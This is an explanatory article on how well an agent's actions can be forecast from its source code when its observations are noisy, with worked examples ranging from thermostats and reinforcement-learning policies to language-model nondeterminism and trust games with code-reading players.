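# Predicting an AI agent's behaviour from its source code when its observations are noisy

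## What is left unknown when an agent's source code is known?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Some agents are computer programs whose source code people or other programs can read. The code determines how the agent responds to every possible input but not which input it receives, so someone who has read every line may still be unable to predict the agent's next action.

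One of the simplest examples is a heating controller with one line of code, which switches the heating on when its thermometer reads below 20 degrees and leaves it off otherwise. Anyone who has read that line can predict what the controller will do in a room at 12 degrees, but not in a room at 20 degrees. The thermometer is wrong by a few tenths of a degree, and by a different amount each time, so it may show 19.8 or 20.2 at the same air temperature. The code doesn't determine which reading comes up, so rereading it or using more computing power wouldn't help.

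### The parts of the problem

*Source code* here means everything that determines how the agent responds to an input. For the controller, that is its one line of code. For an agent built on a language model, it includes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the ordinary program around them. The *state* is the actual condition of the world, in this case the temperature of the room. An *observation* is the data the agent receives as input, such as a thermometer reading, a message or the output of a software tool. *Observation noise* is random variation in the observation while the state stays the same.

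*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that can check a mailbox with an imperfect sensor. When there is mail in the box, the sensor reports it with probability 0.92. When the box is empty, the sensor still reports mail with probability 0.05. The effects of the robot's actions can depend on anything in the state, including whether there is mail, but its program can choose actions based only on what the robot observes, such as the sensor's report, and what it remembers of earlier observations.

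A *policy* is the rule, fixed by the source code, that maps observations and memory to an action or to probabilities of actions. The *input distribution* gives the probability of each possible observation. The *action distribution* gives the probability of each action, and follows from the policy and the input distribution together. Suppose the robot's policy is to reach into the box whenever the sensor reports mail. While there is mail, it reaches in on 92 per cent of its checks. If its policy were to reach in every time, its action would be certain even though the sensor was just as noisy. Noise matters to a forecast only where it can change what the agent does, so the heating controller is hard to predict at 20 degrees but not at 12.

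All this fits into one formula:

a = f(o, m, r)

Here f is the agent's source code, a its action, o its observation, m the contents of its memory, and r its *internal randomness*, meaning the random numbers the program generates. A *predictor* is any person, program or agent that knows f and tries to forecast a.

The agent's memory is an unknown that is easy to overlook. A slightly better controller might switch the heating on below 19.5 degrees, switch it off above 20.5, and in between leave it as it was. A predictor who knows the code and sees a reading of 20.0 still cannot forecast the action without knowing whether the heating is already on. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the general case as an update rule, in which the agent computes its next internal state from its present one, its last action, the new observation and a fresh random draw.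 Memory carries the effects of earlier chance events forward without being a separate source of chance, so one misreading at six o'clock can leave the heating on at half past six.

### Three ways of not knowing the action

The predictor may not have done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer missed, thinking will not reveal the output; somebody has to look at the coin. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, the observer needs only time to calculate the digit, not more facts about the world. Uncertainty about the result of a fully specified calculation that nobody has carried out is called *logical uncertainty*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal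 survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, defines it more broadly as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. Running the program removes logical uncertainty about its output. There is almost none with the one-line controller, but someone who has a language model's weights and the exact prompt will usually have little idea of the reply until a machine has computed it.

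Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the result of a known calculation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) makes the corresponding point about programs. Standard arithmetic can prove what any program that halts will output, so a reasoner whose probabilities fully respect arithmetic must give that output probability one. (Programs that may never halt are harder to deal with.) If such a reasoner gives the controller a fifty per cent chance of switching on, it must therefore be uncertain about the controller's input rather than the calculation.

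The most obvious unknown input is the observation. To remove this uncertainty, the predictor must see the observation itself. For example, a predictor that hung a perfect thermometer beside the controller's noisy one would know the exact temperature, but not what the controller's thermometer had shown.

Lu and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the observation probabilities are known, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of those probabilities. In their example, the designer of an agent that plays arcade games may not know which game it will face, and even if the designer knows that it is Tetris, the shape of the next piece is random. The distinction matters a lot to anyone who works from source code, because the code does not contain the input distribution, which depends on the thermometer and the room. Someone with only the code can say what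 the controller would do at each reading but has no grounds for any particular probability of "on", whereas someone who has tested the thermometer for a month can give a probability and defend it.

Lastly, the program may draw random numbers. Suppose the controller waits a random number of seconds before it switches on, so that a whole street of heating systems does not start at the same moment after a power cut. Even a predictor who has the thermometer reading and has done every possible calculation cannot tell how long the controller will wait without knowing the number drawn. How hard that number is to get depends on where it comes from. A hardware generator takes it from a physical process. Most programs instead use a pseudorandom generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value, the seed, so anyone with the code and the seed can compute the same sequence. The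 Software Security Group at Reliable Software Technologies did something close to this with an online poker program and consistently predicted the hands.

Mathematically, there is almost no difference between o and r. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) treats every program as deterministic and includes an infinite list of random numbers in its input. Given o, m and r, a predictor with unlimited computing power can be certain of the action of any program that halts. Without o or r, it can only assign the action a probability. The distinction between o and r is still useful in practice, because whoever runs a program can often choose its seed but cannot choose a thermometer's errors.

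### Shared and independent noise

A predictor may know the result of a random draw or only the distribution it comes from. Computer scientists make this distinction between the imagined adversaries they use to analyse online algorithms, which have to act before they have seen all of their input. The "oblivious" adversary knows the code but not the results of the random draws. The strongest adversary also knows the results, so randomising gives no protection against it.

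The same distinction applies when a predictor uses the source code to run a second copy of the agent and watches what it does. How well the copy predicts the agent depends on the noise it receives. With *shared noise*, the copy receives the same random draws as the agent. With *independent noise*, it receives fresh draws from the same distribution. When the mail robot checks a full box, a copy that gets the robot's own sensor report always acts as the robot does. A copy that gets a report from a second sensor, with the same error rates but independent errors, acts as the robot does about 85 per cent of the time (0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08), even though the predictor has the right code and has run it correctly.

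The copy might also see the same thermometer reading but draw its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues allow for this in their definitions of games in which each player submits a program that can read the others. In the correlated version, all the programs receive one common random sequence and each also has a private one. In the uncorrelated version, each program has only a private sequence. Oesterheld discussed the difference with Filan in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Without common randomness, he said, a program has to feed its own random numbers to its simulation of the opponent, and the simulated opponent may then act quite differently from the real one. Filan thought this case might be more realistic, since a program can sample from the distribution of the other's actions without learning what the other will actually do, though he added that he might only be restating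 his own greater belief in private randomness.

Filan is surely right about noise from physical sensors, at least before the agent acts, because a predictor rarely has access to the readings from the agent's own sensor. Afterwards, if the system has logged its inputs and random draws, replaying them is prediction under shared noise and should reproduce the action exactly.

### Why theorists treat agents as programs

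Agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, often takes the agent to be a program that others can read, partly because this could be literally true of AI systems. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system it uses to decide how much to donate and to whom. A person may have a vague model of how someone else thinks but cannot run that person's brain. It is also hard to judge how alike even two brothers are, whereas it is normal to have two copies of the same program. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the same mathematics could describe smart contracts, or language models that interact under prompts that each side can read.

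It is less clear how often anyone will want an agent's source code to be open. Programs already trade against each other in financial markets, but Oesterheld concedes that firms there do not want competitors to learn how their trading bots work. So far, agents with open source code are mostly a model of how things could go.

The other attraction is precision, because questions such as "can an agent foresee its own choice?" can be stated mathematically for programs but are vague for people. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accordingly lists logical uncertainty as a separate problem, alongside decision theory and realistic world-models. However, the theory assumes knowledge that many agents lack. A forum post, *Three questions about source code uncertainty*,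 asks how a theory of programs that know their own code applies to people, who do not know theirs. One reply seems about right in saying that a person today lacks the facts about her source code, and that even if a complete brain scan gave her those facts, she would still be uncertain of much that followed from them.

### What the formula leaves out

In a = f(o, m, r), observations come in through one channel, actions go out through another, and nothing disturbs the program in between. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this picture with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what any given game will do with a given input. His counterpart, Emmy, acts in the real world. She is smaller than the world she has to reason about, is made of the same kind of parts as it, and has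 no clean boundary across which inputs arrive.

The heating controller shares some of Emmy's problems, partly because it is hardware as well as code. *Embedded Agency* points out that an AI may know its source code perfectly and still not know perfectly the hardware it runs on, which a cosmic ray could damage. If a relay in the controller sticks, the heating stays on whatever f specifies. For a sound device, this possibility changes the forecast only slightly, but even a forecast at 12 degrees is not quite certain.

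The controller also heats the room whose temperature it measures. This is a *closed loop*, a setting in which the agent's actions change the state it observes next, so nobody can determine the input distribution without considering the policy. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* starts from a clean boundary between agent and environment, but its framework still faces the difficulty that the inputs an agent gets depend on how it responds to them, much as what people type into a search engine depends on what the search engine can do.

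An agent's source code does not show whether the world contains other copies of the agent. If two identical controllers run in the same room, each one's actions affect the other's readings. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent adds another copy to the world, and if the agent learns of the forecast, the forecast becomes one of its observations.

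## How does noise in the observations turn into uncertainty about the action?

Take an agent with no memory and no internal randomness, and a predictor that knows the state s and how often each observation occurs in it. Every observation leads to exactly one action. To find the probability of an action, the predictor lists the observations that lead to it and adds up their probabilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(o | s), summed over every o for which f(o) = a

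The code determines which observations belong in the sum, and facts about the sensor determine how much each one contributes. The mail robot reaches in when its sensor reports mail and not otherwise, so the sum has a single term, which is 0.92 if the box is full and 0.05 if it is empty. If the state of the box is unknown, the predictor has to average over the two states. With a 30 per cent chance of mail, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 31 per cent. Looking into the box would change the forecast to 92 or 5 per cent, and the uncertainty that remained would come from the sensor's noise.

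Internal randomness adds one factor. Write π(a | o) for the probability that the program chooses a when it receives o. Then:

P(a | s) = Σ P(o | s) × π(a | o), summed over every o

One of Lu and colleagues' example game-playing agents chooses an action at random with a small probability, to explore. Suppose the mail robot followed its sensor on 90 per cent of checks and tossed a coin on the rest. It would then reach into a full box with probability 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 88 per cent. If the agent has a memory, the predictor repeats the calculation for each possible state of the memory and weights each result by the probability of that state. When there are too many observations to list, the predictor can estimate the answer by running the program on randomly drawn inputs.

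### The controller near its threshold

Now give the heating controller a worse thermometer, whose errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The controller still switches on below 20 degrees. In a room at 20.5 degrees it switches on only if the thermometer reads more than half a degree too low, which happens with probability 0.31, so it stays off with probability 0.69. At 23 degrees the thermometer would have to read more than three degrees too low, and the controller stays off with probability 0.9987. In general, at a true temperature T with noise of standard deviation σ:

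P(off | T) = Φ((T − 20) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error lies below z standard deviations.

There are two common ways to measure what the predictor still doesn't know. One is the accuracy of its best guess. If it must name a single action, it should name the most probable one, and at 20.5 degrees it will be right 69 per cent of the time. No predictor that lacks the reading can do better. The other measure is entropy, which Lu and colleagues define as the expected number of bits needed to identify the outcome:

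H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible actions

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The controller's action has an entropy of 0.89 bits at 20.5 degrees and about 0.015 bits at 23 degrees.

With only two actions, the entropy always falls as the best guess becomes more accurate, but with more actions, equally accurate best guesses can have different entropies. For example, suppose an agent's most probable action also has probability 0.69, but the other 0.31 is spread evenly over eight alternatives. The best guess is as accurate as before, yet the entropy is 1.82 bits, because a predictor whose guess is wrong has little idea which alternative the agent took. Best-guess accuracy is probably the better measure for someone who has to bet on one action, and entropy for someone who has to prepare for all of them.

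Entropy also measures how much of the noise reaches the action. If the thermometer displays tenths of a degree, its reading at this noise level has an entropy of about 5.4 bits. When the true temperature is 20.5 degrees, the action has an entropy of only 0.89 bits, because the controller takes the same action for many different readings, such as 20.1 and 22.7. The action of a deterministic policy without memory can never have more entropy than the observation, and it usually has much less.

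### Distance from a boundary between actions

The forecast depends on how far the true temperature is from the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The designer, unlike the predictor, can change that distance. Suppose the controller took 16 readings with independent errors and acted on their average. Averaging would divide the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of 16, reducing it from 1 degree to 0.25 degrees. At 20.5 degrees, the room would then be two standard deviations from the threshold instead of half of one, and the controller would stay off with probability 0.977. The table gives the probability of staying off for this controller, the original one, and one with a thermometer twice as noisy.

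| True temperature | Standard deviation 0.25 (average of 16) | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20.5 | 0.977 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 21.0 | 0.99997 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 23.0 | almost 1 | 0.9987 | 0.93 |

Averaging narrows the band of temperatures in which the controller is hard to predict but doesn't remove it. In a room at exactly 20 degrees, the two actions are still equally likely. Averaging also reduces only independent errors. A thermometer mounted above a radiator reads high every time, so the average of 16 readings is just as high.

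Language models have the same kind of boundary. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Under "greedy decoding" the program always takes the most probable one, so the boundary lies wherever the two most probable tokens tie. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many prompts the machine processes together). The models and prompts stayed the same, but the set-ups added numbers in different orders, which changed how the sums were rounded. In one example, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent on one set-up and "have" had 43.91 per cent. On another, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, so the model wrote a different word and the two answers diverged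 from there.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points when it calculated in a common 16-bit format. With 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors, the accuracy did not vary. This is not strictly observation noise, because the input was identical and the variation arose in the hardware. But as with observation noise, a small error can change the output by pushing a value across a threshold, and the remedy is to make the errors smaller.

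Some choices are stable even without the extra precision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured token probabilities while varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 moved much less. So when one token has a probability near 1, the noise is smaller and that token is further from a tie with any other. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how much repeated runs would differ. That would help a predictor, because the probabilities show how close each choice was to a boundary.

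An action can be certain even when the input is noisy. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the controller at 23 degrees always has some chance of switching on. But a real thermometer might never be wrong by more than half a degree, and then the controller is certain to stay off in any room above 20.5 degrees. A sensor that gives no information can also make the action certain. In Boutilier and colleagues' example, the mail robot's sensor always reports "no mail" when the robot is outside the mailroom, whether or not there is mail. Because the report is always the same there, a predictor knows exactly what the robot will do with it.

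Memory can make an action more predictable by moving the decision boundary away from the true temperature. In a room at 20 degrees, with a fairly good thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the one-line controller is equally likely to choose on or off. The earlier controller with two thresholds, at 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, stays off with probability 0.994 if it is already off, because the reading would have to be half a degree too low to switch it on.

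### If the predictor is wrong about the noise

These probabilities are correct only if the predictor has the right description of the sensor. Suppose it believes that the standard deviation is 1 degree when it is really 2. At 20.5 degrees this makes little difference, since the predictor calculates a 0.31 chance that the controller switches on and the true chance is 0.40. At 23 degrees the predictor calculates 0.00135 and the true chance is 0.067, so its estimate is too low by a factor of about 50.

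A standard measure of how far a wrong forecast is from the right one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected number of extra bits needed to encode the action using the wrong forecast. It is zero if the forecast is right and positive otherwise. The same mistake about the thermometer gives a divergence of 0.03 bits at 20.5 degrees and 0.28 bits, about ten times as much, at 23 degrees, where the controller seemed easy to predict.

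The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Suppose the thermometer's errors fit the predictor's model in 99 readings out of 100, but a loose wire makes it read zero in the other one. In a room at 23 degrees, the controller then switches on with probability 0.011, about eight times the forecast. When a forecaster who has read the code gives an action a very low probability, that figure depends mostly on assumptions about rare sensor errors, so I would trust their forecast of 30 per cent much more than their forecast of one in a thousand.

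### Forecasting a whole run

When the agent acts over many steps, a predictor may want the probability of an entire history of observations and actions. To get it, the predictor multiplies together the probability of each observation given everything that came before and the probability of each action given what the agent has observed and remembers. The code supplies the action probabilities but not the observation probabilities.

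Small chances of error at each step add up over a long run. If a predictor forecasts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent, it forecasts all 100 steps of a run correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The controller at a steady 23 degrees seemed almost certain to stay off at any one reading. But if it takes one reading a minute, with independent errors, the forecast "off all day" has only a 14 per cent chance of being right.

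How often a predictor gets a whole run right depends on how its errors are spread across runs, as well as on its accuracy per step. If all the errors fall in the same few runs, say because the sensor is either sound or broken for a whole day, a predictor that is right on 99 per cent of steps can be right about 99 per cent of runs. If every run of 100 steps contains exactly one error, the same accuracy per step leaves it wrong about every run. Entropy is easier to work with, because the entropy of a run is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each taken given the steps before it. Where earlier steps help predict later ones, the total is smaller than it would be if the steps were independent.

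The figure of 0.37 also applies only to a forecast made before the run begins. A predictor that observes each action and updates its forecast is still right about the next action 99 per cent of the time. That may be enough for someone who can stop the agent at any moment, but not for someone who has to approve a day's work in advance.

### Feedback

Requiring a forecast to be right at every step is a strict standard. If the heating comes on for one minute in a day, the forecast "off all day" is wrong, even though the room is hardly any warmer. In a closed loop, such a small deviation may die out or grow.

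The controller damps the effects of misreadings. If a misreading switches the heating on at 20.5 degrees, the true temperature rises further from the threshold, so the next reading is more likely to switch the heating off. An hour later, the room is at about the temperature it would have been without the misreading. Other loops amplify small differences. The usual measure of whether differences shrink or grow is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two runs start slightly apart, the difference between them after t steps is roughly the initial difference times e^(λt), for as long as it stays small. The runs converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive.

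Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether small disturbances grow or shrink under policies trained by three standard methods. They used seven deterministic simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. In the simple tasks, two of the methods produced policies that damped a small disturbance, while the third, Dreamer V3, produced mild chaos. In the four complex tasks, every method produced policies that amplified the disturbance. In one of the walking tasks, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movement after about 50 steps. Under a controller that did nothing, disturbances neither grew nor shrank exponentially in any task, so the instability came from the trained policies and not from the simulated bodies alone. Young and Pugeault disturbed the state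 rather than the observation, but a misread observation would have a similar effect because it changes the action, which in turn changes the state.

Better sensors help little in such a loop. The reciprocal of the exponent, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, which *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. Young and Pugeault later measured an exponent of 0.19 for one policy that made a simulated humanoid walk. If that is a rate per step, a difference of one part in ten thousand grows to full size in about 48 steps, and measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend the prediction by only about 12 steps.

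Changing the policy works much better. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) picked the best of 128 runs from each trained policy, then trained the policy further to stay close to that run. The exponent for the walking humanoid fell from 0.19 to 0.0034, so amplification that took 48 steps now takes about 2,700, and the humanoid walked as well as before. They report a roughly tenfold reduction for both training methods they tried, but their figures support this for only one. With the other, the exponent fell threefold at best and rose slightly in one of the six tasks. All the exponents also remained positive, so the further training slowed the amplification without reversing it.

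Language-model agents amplify small differences too, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software faults. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of the text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in one file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

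Both of those runs used greedy decoding, so the agent did not choose its words at random. Across the study, switching off that randomness made runs diverge later (for one agent, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th) but didn't make the overall scores any steadier. This would be expected of a loop that amplifies differences, because any difference left after removing the largest source of noise can still grow to full size, a little later.

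### Averages that stay predictable

The same coding agents were much easier to predict over many tasks than on a single task. One of them solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average, and when Bjarnason and colleagues ran the benchmark ten times, its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Yet on about 37 per cent of the tasks, five attempts included both successes and failures. Someone who knew the agent well could have forecast its score to within a few points without being able to say whether it would fix a particular fault.

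This is mostly an effect of averaging. If the agent had an independent 34.4 per cent chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The real standard deviation is lower because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and these tasks add little variation.

Averages over time can be predictable for a similar reason, even in a chaotic loop. Two runs that start close together soon diverge, but both may spend the same share of their time in each region of possible states. Those shares make up the system's "invariant distribution", which a forecaster can often work out even when the path itself can't be predicted. For the heating controller, the average follows mostly from the heat balance. If the heater supplies 2 kilowatts when on and the room loses 0.8 kilowatts on average, then over a month in which the room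 stays near 20 degrees the heating must be on for about 40 per cent of the time, regardless of which minutes the thermometer got wrong.

Engineers who study electricity demand rely on the fact that many devices together can be easier to predict than any one of them. *Ensemble of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2017) shows how a large group of similar devices settles into a stationary distribution, even though the devices face random disturbances and switch on and off partly at random. *Safe Protocol for Controlling Power Consumption by a Heterogeneous Population of Loads* (2012) covers a large, mixed population of cooling units, where each unit keeps switching between full power and none while total demand settles at a steady value. But when an operator suddenly changes the temperature setting of all the units at once, the total swings up and down before settling again. Averaging over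 many agents removes only the noise they don't share, so if a thousand controllers took their readings from one faulty weather service, their average would be no easier to predict than any one of them.

Averages over time are also less informative when mistakes can be permanent. Boutilier and colleagues call a state "absorbing" if the system can never leave it. Suppose the controller has a safety cut-out that locks the heating off for good after a single reading above 60 degrees. If the loose wire can produce such a reading, a month's average depends on whether and when that happened, and the predictor can learn little about the next run from one long run. The share of locked controllers across ten thousand homes may still be easy to forecast, but that is little help to anyone who wants to know whether their own house will be warm.

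## What does one agent gain by reading the code of another whose choices it cannot fully predict?

The heating controller behaves the same way whether or not anyone has read its code, but an agent that does business with its reader may behave differently, because its programmer knew the code would be read and could choose the action probabilities with that reader in mind.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models a case in which only one agent can examine the other. Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. Before she responds, Alice may analyse the robot by studying its code or running a copy, which reduces her payoff by a fixed amount. She then chooses the best option for herself given what she has learnt, breaking ties in Bob's favour.

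If an agent reading the robot's code can predict its random numbers, she learns its exact action, as she would by running a copy with shared noise. If she can't, she learns only the probability of each action, as she would from an unlimited number of runs with independent noise. Kovařík and colleagues call the first case pure-strategy simulation and the second mixed-strategy simulation.

Suppose Bob's robot plays rock-paper-scissors, using its own random number generator to pick each move with probability one third. Alice wins every time if she can learn the exact move by analysing the robot's code, but the analysis is useless if she can learn only the probabilities. Bob could instead choose at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Alice could then learn the move from either kind of analysis, because Bob made the random choice before she read the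 code.

### The trust game

Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000 for an investment that will make a $40,000 profit. Alice can walk out or trust the robot with the money. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate and split the profit with her, or defect and steal the loan. The table gives the payoffs to Alice and Bob, in that order, in thousands of dollars. It includes a partial trust option that isn't available in the basic game.

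| Robot's action | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partly | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot analyse the robot, Bob makes more from a thieving robot than from an honest one whenever she trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing. This is the only Nash equilibrium of the basic game, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

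Now suppose that Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what Bob's robot will do. If Bob always sent an honest robot, she would save the money and trust it blindly, but if she always trusted blindly, Bob would send a thief. So both randomise. With these payoffs, Alice checks 80 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bob sends a thief 2 per cent of the time. Alice makes $17,600 on average and Bob makes $20,000, much more than either makes when she walks out.

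Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2023 that exact prediction has a similar effect in every "generalised trust game". A generalised trust game is any game in which both players would do better than in every existing equilibrium if Bob could publicly commit to one action.

The result fails if Alice learns only the probabilities. Suppose Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after checking. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it earns her, in thousands of dollars:

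20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

At p = 102/120, or 85 per cent, Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot just covers the price of the check. But Bob can set p lower, because Alice has already spent the $2,000 when she decides whether to trust the robot. She will trust it as long as 120p − 100 is not negative, which means down to p = 100/120, or 83.3 per cent. At that rate Bob makes $33,333 each time she trusts the robot, compared with $20,000 from an honest one, so he has no reason to send a more honest robot. The check now costs Alice $2,000 and leads to a deal that is worth nothing on average, so she stops checking. That returns both players to the basic game, and she walks out.

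The argument holds for any price above zero, so lowering the price doesn't help. Bob could offer to pay for the analysis, but Kovařík and colleagues point out that Alice would then be tempted to do it carelessly and keep some of the money. Her underlying problem is that she can't commit to checking. If she could commit to checking every robot and refusing any that cooperated less than 95 per cent of the time, Bob would send one that cooperated exactly that often, and she would make $12,000 after paying for the check.

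### When Alice can trust a little

Alice can solve the problem without any promise by trusting the robot only partially. For example, she might secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, which lowers the profit but limits what the robot can steal. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen.

Bob again lowers the cooperation rate, p, from 100 per cent, but this time he stops sooner. In thousands of dollars, full trust earns Alice 120p − 100 and partial trust earns her 35p − 25, which are equal at p = 75/85, or 88.2 per cent. Below that rate, Alice would switch to partial trust, and Bob's average earnings would fall from about $29,400 to about $11,800. So he stops there, where trusting the robot still earns Alice about $5,900. (Kovařík and colleagues print the two limiting rates as 83.5 and 88.3 per cent, slightly above the exact values.)

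In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2 per cent robot but sometimes sends one that always steals. Alice sometimes buys the analysis, then trusts the 88.2 per cent robot fully and walks away from the thief. When she does not buy it, she gives partial trust. At a price of $2,000, Bob sends the thief 8 per cent of the time and Alice buys the analysis 31 per cent of the time. She makes about $3,400 on average and he makes about $17,200. The probability that Bob sends the thief rises in proportion to the price, and above about $4,760 the arrangement is no longer worthwhile for Alice.

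Kovařík and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Learning the probabilities cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players in any finite two-player game where the robot sees Alice's choice before it acts. The proof assumes that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. The robot can respond as harshly as possible to every choice but one, which makes the remaining choice attractive even when it gives Alice no more than she could guarantee herself whatever the robot did. She then has no reason to pay for the analysis. The basic trust game belongs to this class because the robot has a decision to make only if Alice trusts it, so it makes no difference whether the robot sees her choice.

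Learning the probabilities does help at low prices if two conditions hold. First, some level of partial trust must offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust, as it does here (10 to 25, against 20 to 100). Second, Bob's reward for honest dealing under full trust must be high enough that he would rather keep it than steal more often from a warier Alice. A similar result has been proved for some games in which the players must agree on a project before the question of trust arises.

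These theorems show that a better equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. Alice walking out remains an equilibrium whenever she can learn only probabilities, because if Bob always sends the same robot, she gains nothing by paying to analyse it. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that determining which games benefit from such analysis is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no method that does it quickly for every large game.

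Exact prediction can be worse for both players than learning only the probabilities of each action. Suppose Bob, after an honest deal, has to keep his profit in an account protected by a password. If Alice can predict his random numbers, she can predict the password and empty the account, so he refuses to deal with her. A randomly generated password is safe if she can learn only probabilities. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct a game in which learning the probabilities makes both players better off and learning the exact action doesn't.

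### Sensor noise in place of dice

A robot that draws no random numbers can present Alice with the same problem if it acts on a noisy sensor whose readings she can't see. Suppose Bob keeps a room at 20 degrees, and the robot steals whenever its thermometer there reads above 21, which happens one time in six. The program is deterministic, but even after reading the code and testing the thermometer, Alice can only predict that the robot will cooperate with probability 83.3 per cent. Her options and payoffs are the same as if the robot had rolled a die.

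This is closely related to the economist John Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem, which deals with a puzzle about equilibria in which players randomise. In the basic trust game with exact prediction, Alice does equally well by checking and by trusting blindly, so it is unclear why she should check 80 per cent of the time rather than 70. Harsanyi answered by supposing that each player's payoffs vary slightly at random and that only that player sees the variation.

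For example, the price of the analysis might vary daily between $1,900 and $2,100, with every price equally likely and only Alice aware of it. In equilibrium, she checks when the price is below $2,060 and trusts without checking when it is above. She never randomises, and on almost every day one choice is strictly better for her. But Bob doesn't know the price, so to him she seems to check at random 80 per cent of the time. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium with randomising players can be approximated in this way as closely as one likes by making the variations smaller, provided they are independent between players and have smooth distributions.

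A noisy observation is no longer equivalent to a dice roll when it also carries information about what is at stake for Alice. Suppose a theft costs her $40,000 on half of all days and $160,000 on the others, so the average is still $100,000. Only the robot can tell which kind of day it is. It never steals on a $40,000 day and steals one time in three on a $160,000 day. It still cooperates five times out of six, but every theft now costs Alice $160,000, so trusting the robot loses her $10,000 on average instead of breaking even.

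So the overall probability of each action isn't enough for Alice. She needs the probability of each action in each state, and her expected payoff from a choice c is:

Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × u(c, a, s), summed over every state s and action a

Here u is her payoff. When the noise is unrelated to her payoffs, this reduces to the calculation she would make for a robot with dice. Harsanyi's variations affect payoffs, but only those of the player who sees them, and by an amount that shrinks towards zero. A real sensor may well not meet that condition, since agents are usually given sensors to observe something that matters.

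### Programs that read each other

Alice can read the source code of Bob's robot, but Bob has no such access to Alice. In a program game, by contrast, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. Game theorists call a Nash equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium, a term Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Oesterheld described to Filan, each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. If both give, each gets $3. But whatever the other player does, taking pays $1 more than giving, so two people playing directly both take and get $1 each. In the program game, both could submit a program that gives if the other program's text is identical to its own and takes otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting anything else.

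This kind of cooperation is very fragile, since one extra space in either program ends it. Text checks can also be exploited. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from about 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents for particular words, and he thought the winner had contained those words and defected anyway.

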